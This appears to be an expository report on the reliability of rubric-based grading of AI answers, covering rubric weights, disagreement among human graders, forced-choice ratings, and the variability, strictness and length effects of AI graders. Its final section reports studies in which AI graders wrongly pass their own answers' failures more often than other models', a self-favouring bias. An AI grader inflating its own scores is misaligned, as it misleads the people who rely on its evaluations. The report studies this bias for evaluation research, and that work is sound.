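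On 2,707 comparisons where both sets of scores produced a winner, disagreement with the rater's overall preference rose from 0.6% (16 cases) to 28.8% (780 cases) when average scores replaced the rater's own. The answers, the rule and the rater's overall preference stayed the same. Using a single other rater's scores had a similar effect, so averaging did not cause the rise. On the 2,175 comparisons that allowed this check, disagreement was 0.6% with the rater's own scores, 29.9% with one other rater's and 27.1% with the average.

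The 0.6% overstates how well the rule works. People give their criterion scores and their overall preference together, so the halo effect probably makes the two agree more often. The 28.8% is less surprising because raters in MultiPref often disagree about the overall winner anyway. Some of that 28.8% also presumably comes from inconsistency rather than settled differences in taste.

A rubric score combines the judgements of whoever scored the criteria, using a rule that someone chose. If three physicians score two answers, the totals are evidence of what those physicians think of them. A fourth physician, or a patient, could accept the criteria and the rule and still prefer the answer that scored lower. A company that wants to know what its users prefer therefore has to compare its scores with users' own choices, even if its graders follow the rubric perfectly.

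### Weights that misstate importance

The weights in a rubric are usually somebody's estimate of how important each criterion is, and the estimate can be wrong. Aich and colleagues compared the weights in 60 expert-written rubrics with a panel's votes on which criteria were essential. In 48 of the rubrics, the votes differed enough between criteria to rank them. The rank correlation between weights and votes averaged only 0.195 in those 48, and in 10 it was negative, meaning the experts tended to give more points to criteria that the panel considered less essential.

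However, GPT-5.5 simulated this panel, and RubricBench showed that models often disagree with human experts about what matters. Each criterion can also receive only zero to five votes, so a short rubric could get a negative correlation by chance. The experts may also have had good reasons for their weights, such as giving more points to harder parts of the task. The 10 rubrics are worth reviewing, but only human specialists could establish that their weights are wrong.

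Aich and colleagues also measure how much of the score an answer keeps if it fails one essential criterion and satisfies everything else:

**share kept = 1 − (points for the failed criterion ÷ total points at stake)**

Each criterion counts for its share of the rubric's total points, and penalties are added to that total as positive numbers. In one example, the task is to write a memo on whether to freeze a project for external review. A sensible rubric gives 5 points for the right recommendation with its reason, 3 for reporting a key measurement and 1 for the correct filename. A memo that misses only the recommendation scores 1 − 5/9, or 44%. A badly weighted rubric gives 5 points each for the filename, the measurement and clear headings, and 1 for the recommendation. A memo that misses only the recommendation then scores 1 − 1/16, or 94%.

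For a whole rubric, the researchers report the worst case, which is the share of points an answer keeps after failing the essential criterion with the fewest points. This share averaged 95% across the 60 expert rubrics, the same as for an answer that misses one of 20 equally weighted criteria. An answer that misses one of the 30 equal criteria in ClinConsensus keeps 97%. On a long checklist, failing any one criterion therefore lowers the score only slightly, even if nobody has misjudged the weights, unless the essential criteria carry far more points than the rest.

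Weighting all criteria equally is also a choice, and not always a good one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan et al., 2026) describes two answers to a question about the capital of France. The correct answer, Paris, loses to a wrong one that has a heading and a friendly closing, because the rubric gives each of these features as much weight as correctness.

Equal weights do not give criteria equal influence, as Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. They studied graders that express each verdict as a degree of confidence. Suppose a grader gives an average of 0.95 to answers that warn about bleeding and 0.05 to those that don't, a difference of 0.90. For clarity, it gives an average of 0.60 to clear explanations and 0.40 to unclear ones, a difference of 0.20. A criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by this difference, so with equal weights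 the bleeding criterion counts 4.5 times as much as clarity. The same happens with "met" and "not met" verdicts if the grader recognises some qualities more reliably than others.

Rescaling the scores can give every criterion the same influence, but this makes sense only if the grader can judge each criterion. When Fan and colleagues rescaled scores using the correct verdicts, which a real user would not have, the share of answer groups that a Mistral-7B grader ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. This was partly because a small difference in scores often means that the grader can barely judge the criterion, so rescaling also magnifies the grader's mistakes.

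### How often the weights matter

Better weights seem to improve average results modestly. Yang, Pan and colleagues kept the criteria and verdicts fixed on six collections of answer pairs and changed only the weights. They asked GPT-4.1 which of two criteria was more important, for every pair of criteria and in both orders, and calculated the weights that best fitted its choices. Compared with equal weights, this raised agreement with the preferred answers by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Asking GPT-4.1 to assign the weights directly changed agreement by less than one point in either direction. The researchers chose their method's settings separately for each collection, which probably makes its gains look somewhat larger.

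*From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found even smaller effects. It also held the criteria and verdicts fixed, and compared four ways of combining them, some of which gave less weight to overlapping criteria or added up scores in stages. Agreement with the preferred answers stayed between 72.2% and 73.2% with one grader and between 71.3% and 73.3% with another. The study's starting point already used importance weights from 1 to 5, so it did not test the effect of replacing equal weights with sensible ones.

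These averages can hide changes to individual results. If new weights reverse the winner in 10% of pairs, and half of the reversals are improvements, the average stays the same, even though the change matters to people whose answers now lose.

Whether a change of weights alters a ranking also depends on how close the scores are, since a large gap can survive a change that would reorder close competitors. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) compared Korean students' essays with essays by four AI models on a 16-criterion rubric. The students had the lowest average under the original scoring and under all four alternatives, which included giving every criterion equal weight. The order of the four models varied across the paper's checks, which also included rounding some marks up or down and leaving out essays.

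### Choosing a weighting and declaring it

People often need to pick a winner, as when a company is deciding which of two models to install, so someone has to choose a rule for trading off the criteria. On this view, choosing a rule is fine as long as the company states what it is.

Pan and colleagues tested this on HUMAINE by adding assumptions one at a time. They first picked a winner only when one chatbot dominated the other. They then required each of the four criteria to carry between 20% and 40% of the weight, which also settles cases where three criteria favour one chatbot and the fourth favours the other. Finally, they weighted the criteria equally, which also settles cases where two criteria favour one chatbot, one favours the other and the fourth is tied. The table compares the results with people's own overall choices, leaving out overall ties.

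| Criteria for and against the winner | Assumption needed | Disagreement with the overall choice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one for, none against | every criterion has some weight | 196 of 22,437 (0.9%) |
| Three for, one against | each weight is between 20% and 40% | 28 of 723 (3.9%) |
| Two for, one against, one tied | equal weights | 263 of 2,002 (13.1%) |

This is good evidence for the reply. Weighting the criteria equally gave a winner in 88% of all comparisons, and that winner differed from the person's own choice in only 1.9% of the cases where the person had made one. As in MultiPref, though, people's criterion scores and overall choices were probably not independent, so 1.9% likely understates the disagreement.

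The table also shows that disagreements are concentrated in the cases where the added assumptions decided the result. The disagreement rate in those cases is 13.1%, which the overall rate of 1.9% would hide. Someone who publishes a winner can report which results depend on the declared weights, and perhaps have a person check those.

A declared range of weights can also be chosen to reflect a particular concern. In a second version, Pan and colleagues allowed the criterion for trust, ethics and safety to carry up to 55% of the weight, so a chatbot that lost on that criterion could no longer win automatically by leading on the other three. This change left 238 more comparisons undecided and avoided 14 of the 28 disagreements in the middle row of the table.

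A stated weighting may not be right for a particular person. Pan and colleagues tried to infer individual weights for 80 MultiPref raters from up to four earlier choices in which the criteria conflicted. The inferred weights produced a winner in 110 further comparisons. The rater had an overall preference in 106 of these, and the inferred winner contradicted it in 16 (15%). Two raters had made choices that no set of weights could reproduce. They may have been applying a veto or a priority order, or they may have been inconsistent.

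## Why human graders disagree

Researchers studied disagreement among graders long before AI answers existed. In 1912, Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott reported the marks that 142 teachers had given to the same English examination papers. The marks for a single paper differed by as much as 35 or 40 points out of 100. Teachers in schools with a pass mark of 70 gave similar median marks to those in schools with a pass mark of 75, so the school's pass mark explained little of the spread.

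Starch and Elliott expected more agreement on mathematics, but when they repeated the study in 1913, the marks varied even more widely. Meadows and Billington, who reviewed research on the reliability of marking, report that Starch and Elliott suspected some teachers took marks off for untidiness while others ignored it. Teachers can disagree even in a subject with right and wrong answers if nobody has said whether neatness counts.

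In 1961, Paul Diederich, John French and Sydell Carlton published *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, for which 53 readers from six occupations sorted 300 student essays into nine grades without a rubric. Ninety-four percent of the essays received at least seven different grades. The disagreement followed a pattern, though. A statistical analysis divided the readers into five groups according to whether they cared most about ideas, organisation, style, wording, or mechanics such as spelling and punctuation.

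### Strictness, reactions to cases and changes from day to day

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, separates three kinds of variation in professional judgement. Level noise comes from differences in overall strictness, as when one teacher gives lower marks than another to everything. Pattern noise comes from differences in how people react to particular cases, as when a teacher who is lenient on the whole is harsh on spelling mistakes. Occasion noise is variation within one person, who may give the same essay different marks on Monday and Friday.

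If one strict grader marks every answer, all the scores fall but their order stays the same. Pattern noise and occasion noise can both change the order. *What We Know About Grading* lists early studies that seem to show differences in strictness and occasion noise. In a 1928 study by Lauterbach, teachers gave the same paper very different marks but ranked the students reliably, which is what differences in strictness would produce. In a 1925 study by Hulten, English teachers graded five compositions twice, and 20% of the results changed between pass and fail.

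Researchers separate the kinds of disagreement by splitting up the variance in grades, a measure of how widely the grades spread around their average.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Grader B | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Grader A's marks average 1 point above the overall average of 6, and Grader B's average 1 point below it. Variance is the average of the squared differences from the overall average, so the graders' difference in strictness contributes 1 to the variance. The answers' averages differ from 6 by 2, 0 and −2, so the differences between answers contribute (4 + 0 + 4) ÷ 3 = 2.67.

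If only the grader's strictness and the answer's quality affected the marks, Grader A would have given Answer 3 a 5, which is the overall average of 6, plus 1 for A's leniency, minus 2 for the weak answer. A actually gave it a 6, and B gave it a 2 instead of the predicted 3. On Answer 1, A's mark is a point lower than predicted and B's is a point higher. The differences between actual and predicted marks have a variance of 0.67. Of the total variance of 4.33, answer quality accounts for 62%, strictness for 23% and these remaining differences for 15%.

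Grader A may have given Answer 3 an extra point because its particular fault doesn't bother A much (pattern noise), or because A was in a good mood (occasion noise). One set of marks isn't enough to tell which. Only having A grade the answers again, preferably once A has forgotten them, would help to show which it was.

### Splitting up the HealthBench grades

Borgohain and Mariathas did a similar analysis of the 60,896 physician verdicts in HealthBench. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases, each of which pairs one answer with one criterion. With "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, the analysis treats each verdict as a sum:

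**verdict = overall average + physician's adjustment + criterion's adjustment + remainder**

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Differences in strictness between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, but that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in how often physicians pass a criterion. A physician one standard deviation stricter than average would pass about 69% of cases, and one more lenient by the same amount would pass about 82%. If each of them graded a different chatbot, this difference could easily decide which chatbot looked better. But differences in strictness do little to explain why two physicians disagree on a particular case. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the verdicts of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns,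 the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

The 15.8% attributed to the criterion mostly reflects how hard each criterion is to meet, not how much physicians disagree about it. In a separate analysis of which cases physicians disagreed on, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation, depending on the method. This suggests that a few bad criteria don't cause most of the disagreement. But the analysis covers only the 34 consensus criteria, so it is weak evidence about HealthBench's more specific ones.

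Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the whole 81.8% remainder to pattern and occasion noise. This overstates the noise, because their sum has no term for answer quality. If both physicians fail a poor answer on a criterion that most answers pass, their verdicts add to the remainder even though the physicians agree.

A rough calculation shows how much of the remainder is disagreement. When two people give yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within cases is half the rate at which they differ, here 0.225 ÷ 2 = 0.113, or about 62% of the total variance of 0.181. Strictness accounts for 2.4 percentage points of this, which leaves about 60% for pattern and occasion noise together. These two are by far the largest part of the variance and make up about three quarters of the remainder. The rest of the remainder, about 22% of the total variance, comes from differences between answers that the physicians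 agreed on. The figures are approximate because some cases had more than two physicians.

Nobody can divide that 60% further, because no physician graded the same case twice, but occasion noise could be a large part of it. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies on two occasions. For atypia, a borderline category between harmless and cancerous tissue, the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. From this, Borgohain and Mariathas guess that occasion noise might be 20% to 40% of the remainder in HealthBench. Atypia is especially difficult to diagnose, so the true share could well be lower. It's unlikely to be zero, though, because people who compare chatbot answers or rate research ideas also change their minds between sessions, as earlier sections described.

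How to reduce the disagreement depends on which kind of noise dominates. If it is mostly occasion noise, it has no stable cause, and the main remedy is to average more verdicts. If it is mostly pattern noise, physicians are reacting consistently to something in the cases, and researchers might be able to find out what.

### Looking for a cause

Borgohain and Mariathas tried many possible explanations for the disagreement, and most failed. HealthBench's labels for theme and axis explained almost none of the remaining disagreement. Disagreement did vary somewhat by subject, from 19.2% on questions about expressing uncertainty to 30.0% on seeking missing context, with emergency referrals at 25.8%.

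Medical specialty made little difference to how often physicians disagreed. An AI model sorted the questions into 26 specialties, and no two differed significantly after the researchers corrected for the 300 comparisons between them. Physicians split on 20.8% of cases in family medicine and 25.0% in ophthalmology. They also didn't seem to disagree less when grading questions in their own specialty, but this was a weak test because the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the questions that physician graded.

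The wording of criteria had a small effect on how much graders disagreed. Three AI models sorted the criteria into factual, procedural and normative, with normative criteria being those that ask for a value judgement, such as whether something is appropriate. Graders disagreed more on criteria with more normative language, but wording and length together explained only 1.2% of the disagreement. The three models often differed on which criteria were normative, which may have hidden part of the effect.

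The researchers also tried to predict which cases the physicians would disagree on. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions based on simple features such as length and wording scored 0.58. Predictions based on a numerical summary of the text's meaning, produced by a Google model, scored 0.485. Either method would be of very little help to a company that wanted to send only the contentious cases to extra graders.

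One of the two more promising explanations for disagreement was that some answers are borderline. The researchers measured an answer's quality by its share of "met" verdicts. Physicians split on 38.5% of cases where this share was below 50%, but on only 1.9% where it was above 94%. Across the full range, they disagreed most when the share was in the middle and less at both ends.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic. If two physicians each mark a criterion as met with probability p, independently of each other, they will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% when p is 0.5, but only 9.5% when p is 0.95. The researchers also measured quality and disagreement from the same verdicts. When they estimated each case's quality without using its own verdicts, the share of disagreement that quality explained fell from 8.3% to 3.0%.

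In other fields too, agreement depends on what is being judged. In research that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, agreement among pathologists on breast biopsies was 75.3% overall but 48% for atypia. *What We Know About Grading* describes a 1910 study in which astronomy professors disagreed little about five very good exams, and a 1930 study in which teachers disagreed more about poor papers than about good ones. Graders will therefore look more reliable on a test made up of excellent and terrible answers than they would be on answers from two similar chatbots.

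### Missing context and medical uncertainty

Disagreement may also depend on the kind of uncertainty in the user's question. A separate set of verdicts had already classified each question as involving reducible uncertainty, which more information would resolve, or only irreducible uncertainty, where medicine has no clear answer. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement rates on 8,526 cases.

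| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (reference) |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of a split are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. With reducible uncertainty they are 0.280 ÷ 0.720 = 0.39, and with none they are 0.132 ÷ 0.868 = 0.15. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio of 2.55. For irreducible uncertainty, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.82 to 1.25, so it could modestly raise or lower the odds, but by far less than missing information does.

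Physicians may disagree about an answer when the question leaves out details, because each may assume different ones. Suppose a user asks how much of a painkiller to take but doesn't mention age, weight or kidney disease. One physician may imagine a healthy adult and accept an answer that gives the usual dose, while another imagines a patient with failing kidneys and rejects it. But when the evidence on a treatment is unclear, both physicians can know this and agree that the answer should say so.

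In a second set of labels covering 3,230 cases, physicians disagreed more often when the question gave too little context (35.3% of the time) than when it gave enough (25.8%).

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that adding missing information to the questions could reduce disagreement. That's plausible, but they didn't test it by adding the information and having physicians grade the answers again. The comparison also didn't hold the criteria fixed. Questions with missing information may be graded on whether the answer asked for it, which could be harder to judge than other criteria. The kind of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would probably remain.

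Real users also leave out information, so a test with only complete questions might get more agreement from physicians but measure less of what a health chatbot has to do. It may be better to write a criterion for handling the missing information, such as "Asks about kidney disease before giving a dose".

### How much disagreement limits an AI grader

Disagreement between physicians limits how well any AI grader can match them. When two physicians split, the grader can agree with only one of them. Physicians split in 22.5% of cases, so even a grader that matched every unanimous verdict would agree with at most about 89% of individual verdicts (77.5% + 22.5% ÷ 2).

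GPT-4.1's macro F1 against the physicians is 0.709, and Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that this mainly reflects disagreement among physicians rather than a weakness of the model. Based on their figures, and assuming two physicians per case, one physician's verdicts would have a macro F1 of about 0.68 against the other's, so GPT-4.1 does about as well as a physician. Physicians' disagreement makes a perfect score impossible, but a grader that matched every unanimous verdict and marked every split case as "not met" would still reach about 0.86.

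### Clinicians with a ten-part rubric

HealthBench gives physicians only two options. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". OMNI's ten parts cover accuracy, safety, recognising uncertainty, completeness, clarity, empathy, awareness of context, references, following instructions and avoiding coercion. A panel of 23 experts refined the rubric over three rounds.

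Fifteen clinicians then tried the rubric on 250 items, most of them by AI models, in four settings:

- replies to health questions on Reddit, including 50 from users whom the forum had tagged as physicians
- health-related images and videos
- answers to pharmacists' continuing education questions
- letters from oncologists to family doctors

Three or four clinicians graded each setting. Two clinicians gave the same rating 30.8–53.4% of the time, depending on the setting. Merging "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree" raised the range to 59.3–79.6%.

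Cornelisse and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that many clinicians agreed on the direction of their opinion but differed in its strength. This is probably true to some extent, but merging options can never lower agreement. Most ratings of the text answers were also positive, so clinicians would often agree on the direction by chance. Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.49 to 0.80, so agreement was clearly better than chance in every setting.

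The AC2 calculation excluded ratings of "not applicable", which clinicians used often. For the oncologists' letters, more than half of the ratings for references and for avoiding coercion were "not applicable". Clinicians can therefore disagree about whether a criterion applies as well as whether an answer meets it, and AC2 doesn't measure disagreement about whether it applies.

The instructions may have added some pattern noise. Before rating an item, each clinician had to imagine what an expert would have produced and compare the item with that. Eight of the fifteen were only "somewhat confident" that they could do this. Two clinicians who imagine different ideal letters can apply the same rubric carefully and still give different ratings. A written reference answer would remove this source of variation, but all the graders would then depend on whoever wrote it.

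These clinicians were all investigators on the study, and 13 of them found an introductory meeting with worked examples helpful. Busy clinicians who had no part in the project might agree with each other less.

Published results often don't show this kind of disagreement. In *Reproducible Generative AI Evaluation for Healthcare*, 41 physicians and pharmacists graded 426 answers from an AI system. In the final results, 95.5% of answers were rated correct and 94.4% helpful, but pairs of graders reached consensus in only 60.6% of evaluations. A third person broke the tie in the rest.

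### When more than one grade is reasonable

OMNI's panel removed the neutral option to make clinicians take a side. HealthBench's physicians also had to choose between "met" and "not met", even when they might have defended either. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study what happens when people think several ratings are reasonable but have to pick one.

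The usual way to test an AI grader is to collect several human ratings of each item, merge them into one "correct" rating and count how often the grader matches it. Guerdan and colleagues compare forced-choice ratings, where each person picks one option, with response sets, where each person marks every option that seems reasonable. In a response set, someone who could accept either "toxic" or "not toxic" marks both.

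Forced choice can favour the wrong AI grader. In an invented example, ten people rate a chatbot's joke as toxic or not toxic. Two find only "toxic" reasonable, four find only "not toxic" reasonable, and four find both reasonable but choose "not toxic" when they have to pick. The chatbot's company wants to block any output that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic. To choose between two AI graders, it runs each of them many times on the joke.

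| | Chooses "toxic" when forced | Accepts "toxic" as reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 60% |
| Grader X | 20% | 20% |
| Grader Y | 60% | 60% |

When people have to pick one label, Grader X matches their answers exactly and Grader Y looks much too severe. But 60% of people accept "toxic" as a reasonable label for the joke, so the company should block it, which only Grader Y would do.

The forced choices are missing one number, which an earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, calls β. In this example, β is the share of those who chose "not toxic" who would also have accepted "toxic", and the two kinds of rating are related as follows:

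**share accepting "toxic" = share choosing "toxic" + β × share choosing "not toxic"**

For the people in the example, β is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5, so the share who accept "toxic" is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. For both AI graders, β is 0. If β is unknown, we can conclude from a forced-choice result of 20% only that the share who accept "toxic" is between 20% and 100%.

AI models differ a lot in this respect. In the earlier version, Guerdan and colleagues asked each model the same questions in both formats, ten times per item. When models judged whether summaries were fluent, their estimated β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. Two models could therefore judge the same ratings reasonable but choose differently when forced to pick one.

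The final version covers 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models. The researchers picked the best AI grader first by the usual forced-choice measures and then by measures based on response sets. They compared how well the selected graders did at practical tasks, such as deciding which outputs to block or estimating how many outputs have a given property. Graders picked by forced-choice measures did up to 31% worse.

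That figure is the worst case, and sometimes both methods lead to the same grader. When they don't, the error can be large. In the earlier version, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best for judging fluency on one forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have increased the error in the estimate by 28 percentage points.

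The main weakness is that the researchers had to simulate the human response sets, because the existing collections contained only forced choices. They used a range of values for β, which they took from the AI models, and assumed that everyone who finds the same options reasonable chooses between them in the same way. The experiments therefore show that forced choice can select a much worse grader, but not how often it does so with real people. *Hidden Consensus* does at least show that people accept several answers when they are allowed to.

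Guerdan and colleagues recommend removing the ambiguity where possible, for example by adding a "maybe" option and telling graders exactly when to use it. Where that isn't possible, they suggest collecting response sets. These take graders more effort, but in the experiments, estimating β from a sample of 100 items rated in both formats worked almost as well as collecting complete response sets.

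Response sets would also make splits between physicians easier to interpret, because the current data doesn't distinguish ambiguous cases from real disagreements. If two physicians split on a HealthBench case but each would have accepted the other's verdict, the case is ambiguous. If each considers the other's verdict wrong, they disagree about medicine or about what patients need.

### Differences between groups of graders

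Some disagreement is between demographic groups. In HUMAINE, 23,404 people from 22 demographic groups in the United States and Britain compared 28 chatbots. Their preferences differed more by age than by any other demographic characteristic, and a chatbot's rank could change considerably from one age group to another. Participants held their own conversations with the chatbots, so younger and older people may have asked for different things as well as preferred different answers.

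HUMAINE also found that people rated two chatbots as equal 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time when judging which was better overall. An ordinary conversation about recipes may give people little evidence about a chatbot's ethics or safety, so a tie on these criteria doesn't necessarily mean the chatbots are equally safe.

Experts and the people they serve can also disagree. Parents and physicians differed on how helpful they found AI summaries of notes from a children's cardiac intensive care unit. The dietitians and lay users mentioned earlier likewise wanted different things from an answer about breakfast cereal. Experience within a profession may matter too. The choices of the most senior lawyers in JudgmentBench suggest this, but there were only a few of them.

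Hiring more graders from the same group doesn't remove a difference between groups. HealthBench's low figure for strictness measures only how much physicians differ from one another, so it can't show how much their shared standard differs from that of the people asking the questions.

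## What AI graders add to the variation

An AI grader can return different verdicts on the same answer under the same rubric. Two causes, discussed earlier, are interference from other criteria on the list and trade-offs that the grader makes without stating them. Even without these, a verdict can change when someone runs the grader again or switches to another model. The grader can also favor long answers or its own answers.

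### Running the same grader again

A language model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 open models rate answers to 5,000 prompts, ten times each, at a temperature of 0.7. The models gave overall marks from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. Even the most consistent models differed from their own most frequent mark in 20–30% of ratings, and the least consistent differed in 50–60%.

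An AI grader often gives different results when run again, even at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most probable word. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, used a fixed version of GPT-4.1 to compare two models' answers to 500 prompts. The grader saw each pair in both orders, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts into a win, a loss or a tie. Between identical runs at temperature zero, 21.2% of these outcomes changed, but the total score moved by only about one point out of 100 because most of the changes cancelled out. Of the 105 outcomes that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

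Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, suspects that AI graders change their verdicts between identical runs because of how companies run models on shared hardware. Computers round intermediate results, and the rounding can depend on which other requests a machine is processing at the same time. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of its reasoning may then change too. Ayyagari did not test this explanation, but did find that some graders change their verdicts much more often than others. On one set of comparisons, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5–10%.

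Yorke's rate is probably higher because the two models were closely matched. Another run changed the outcome 43.4% of the time when GPT-4.1 had rated a pair as even, compared with about 5% when it had strongly preferred one answer.

A more consistent grader isn't necessarily a better one. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without any reasoning, reruns changed only 5.6% of outcomes, but this was partly because the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. These instructions also left out a request to look for errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause of the changes.

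Narrow yes-or-no criteria seem to give steadier results than overall marks. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), an AI grader marked 435 geometry exams four times against 28 such criteria, and 94.7% of the students got the same pass or fail result every time, though some of their marks may have changed without crossing the pass mark. In *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual lists, GPT-OSS-120B gave 86–90% of answers the same score in all five runs, even at a temperature of 0.7. Criteria with several levels leave more room for change. Rao and Callison-Burch reran 82 verdicts by GPT-5.6 Luna, mostly on multi-level criteria, and 71 did not change.

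Random variation has little effect on an average over thousands of answers, but it matters a lot to a student with one exam. Averaging several runs reduces this variation. If the grader is consistently too harsh, though, the average will still be too low.

### Strict and lenient graders

AI graders differ in strictness far more than trained people do. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 AI models marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The strictest model's average mark was 219 points lower than the most lenient model's. Yet all 12 models had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, because correlation does not measure strictness.

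On English essays, the strictest and most lenient of 11 AI graders differed by 15–33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%. Comparing the extremes of 11 models with a single pair of people is somewhat unfair, but on a matched measure the AI graders' strictness still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people's.

Strictness also changes when a company updates its model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same company, and strictness shifted in all five, by up to 133 points. A school's average could fall by 133 points from one year to the next because it changed versions, even if its students wrote just as well.

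The same problem affects HealthBench. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) trained medical models and graded them with Google's Gemma-4-31B instead of GPT-4.1. To see what difference this made, they also graded gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose HealthBench scores OpenAI had published.

| Grader | All 5,000 conversations | 1,000 hard conversations | Consensus criteria only |
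|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

Gemma and Qwen graded identical answers, so the 9.4-point gap between them on the full test comes from the graders. GPT-4.1 graded different answers, which came from OpenAI's own run of the tested model. The difference in answers is unlikely to explain the whole gap between GPT-4.1's scores and Gemma's, because OpenAI reported only 57.6 even when it let the tested model reason for much longer.

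Switching the grader from Gemma to Qwen raised gpt-oss-120b's score about as much as training raised the score of Apertus-70B, one of the team's models, which went from 39.4 to 49.3. A company that graded its old model with Gemma and its new one with Qwen could report a large improvement even if the two models gave the same answers.

The gap between two graders depends on the mix of criteria, so subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct for it. Gemma gave a score 6.9 points higher than GPT-4.1 did on the full test, but 6.4 points lower on the consensus criteria. Two models with different strengths might therefore need different corrections. The safe approach is to compare only scores from the same grader, as Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues do with their own models.

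### Longer answers

The trained models in MeditronFO also wrote longer answers. Apertus-70B's average rose from 3,250 characters to 5,061. OpenAI's published code includes an optional adjustment for length:

**adjusted score = score − 1.47 × (characters − 2,000) ÷ 500**

For the trained model, this gives 49.3 − 9.0 = 40.3, and the original model's score falls to 35.7, so the improvement shrinks from about 10 points to 4.6. For another model, Gemma-3-27B, a gain of 0.8 points from training becomes a loss of 1.4.

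A longer answer can meet more criteria, so this doesn't show that the grader was biased towards length. The largest gains from training were in completeness, and irrelevant padding earned no points in Sharma and colleagues' tests, so most of the advantage of long answers may come from their extra content. Researchers could test for a grader bias by comparing the grader's verdicts with physicians' on long and short answers. Until then, the adjustment may remove credit for useful detail as well as for verbosity.

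A grader can more easily favour the longer of two answers when it compares them without a checklist. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested this on two medical models of similar quality. They found a correlation of only about 0.13 between how much longer an answer was and how strongly the grader preferred it.

### The grader's own answers

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether graders favour their own answers even with a rubric. A model might rate its own answers highly because they are good, so the researchers needed to know the right verdicts. They used IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check (such as "no commas"), and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. They then looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the grader wrongly passed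 them:

**self-preference ratio = rate of wrong passes for the grader's own answers ÷ rate of wrong passes for unrelated models' answers**

A grader that is equally lenient to all models' answers has a ratio of 1. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio may be higher because it writes better code, so its remaining mistakes are harder to spot. When the researchers compared answers that were about equally hard to grade, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, but it was 0 in the easiest group. On IFEval, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and few were clearly different from 1. Objective criteria don't prevent self-preference, but its size depends heavily on the model and the task.

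No program can check HealthBench's criteria, so the researchers used the majority vote of five AI graders as the reference. After they corrected for each grader's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points more than the reference did, which could easily change its rank among the leading models. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, overscored itself the most, by 10.9 points, but it also scored GPT-5 12.5 points too low, which suggests that it had trouble telling strong answers from weak ones. Five of the 12 graders scored themselves lower than the reference did. GPT-4.1, the original HealthBench grader, was not among the 12.

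Self-preference was stronger in side-by-side comparisons than in rubric grading. In HealthBench, it was stronger for criteria that deduct points and for some subjects, including communication and emergency referrals. A company that wants to advertise its model's score should at least use a grader from a different company.

### Matching the physicians

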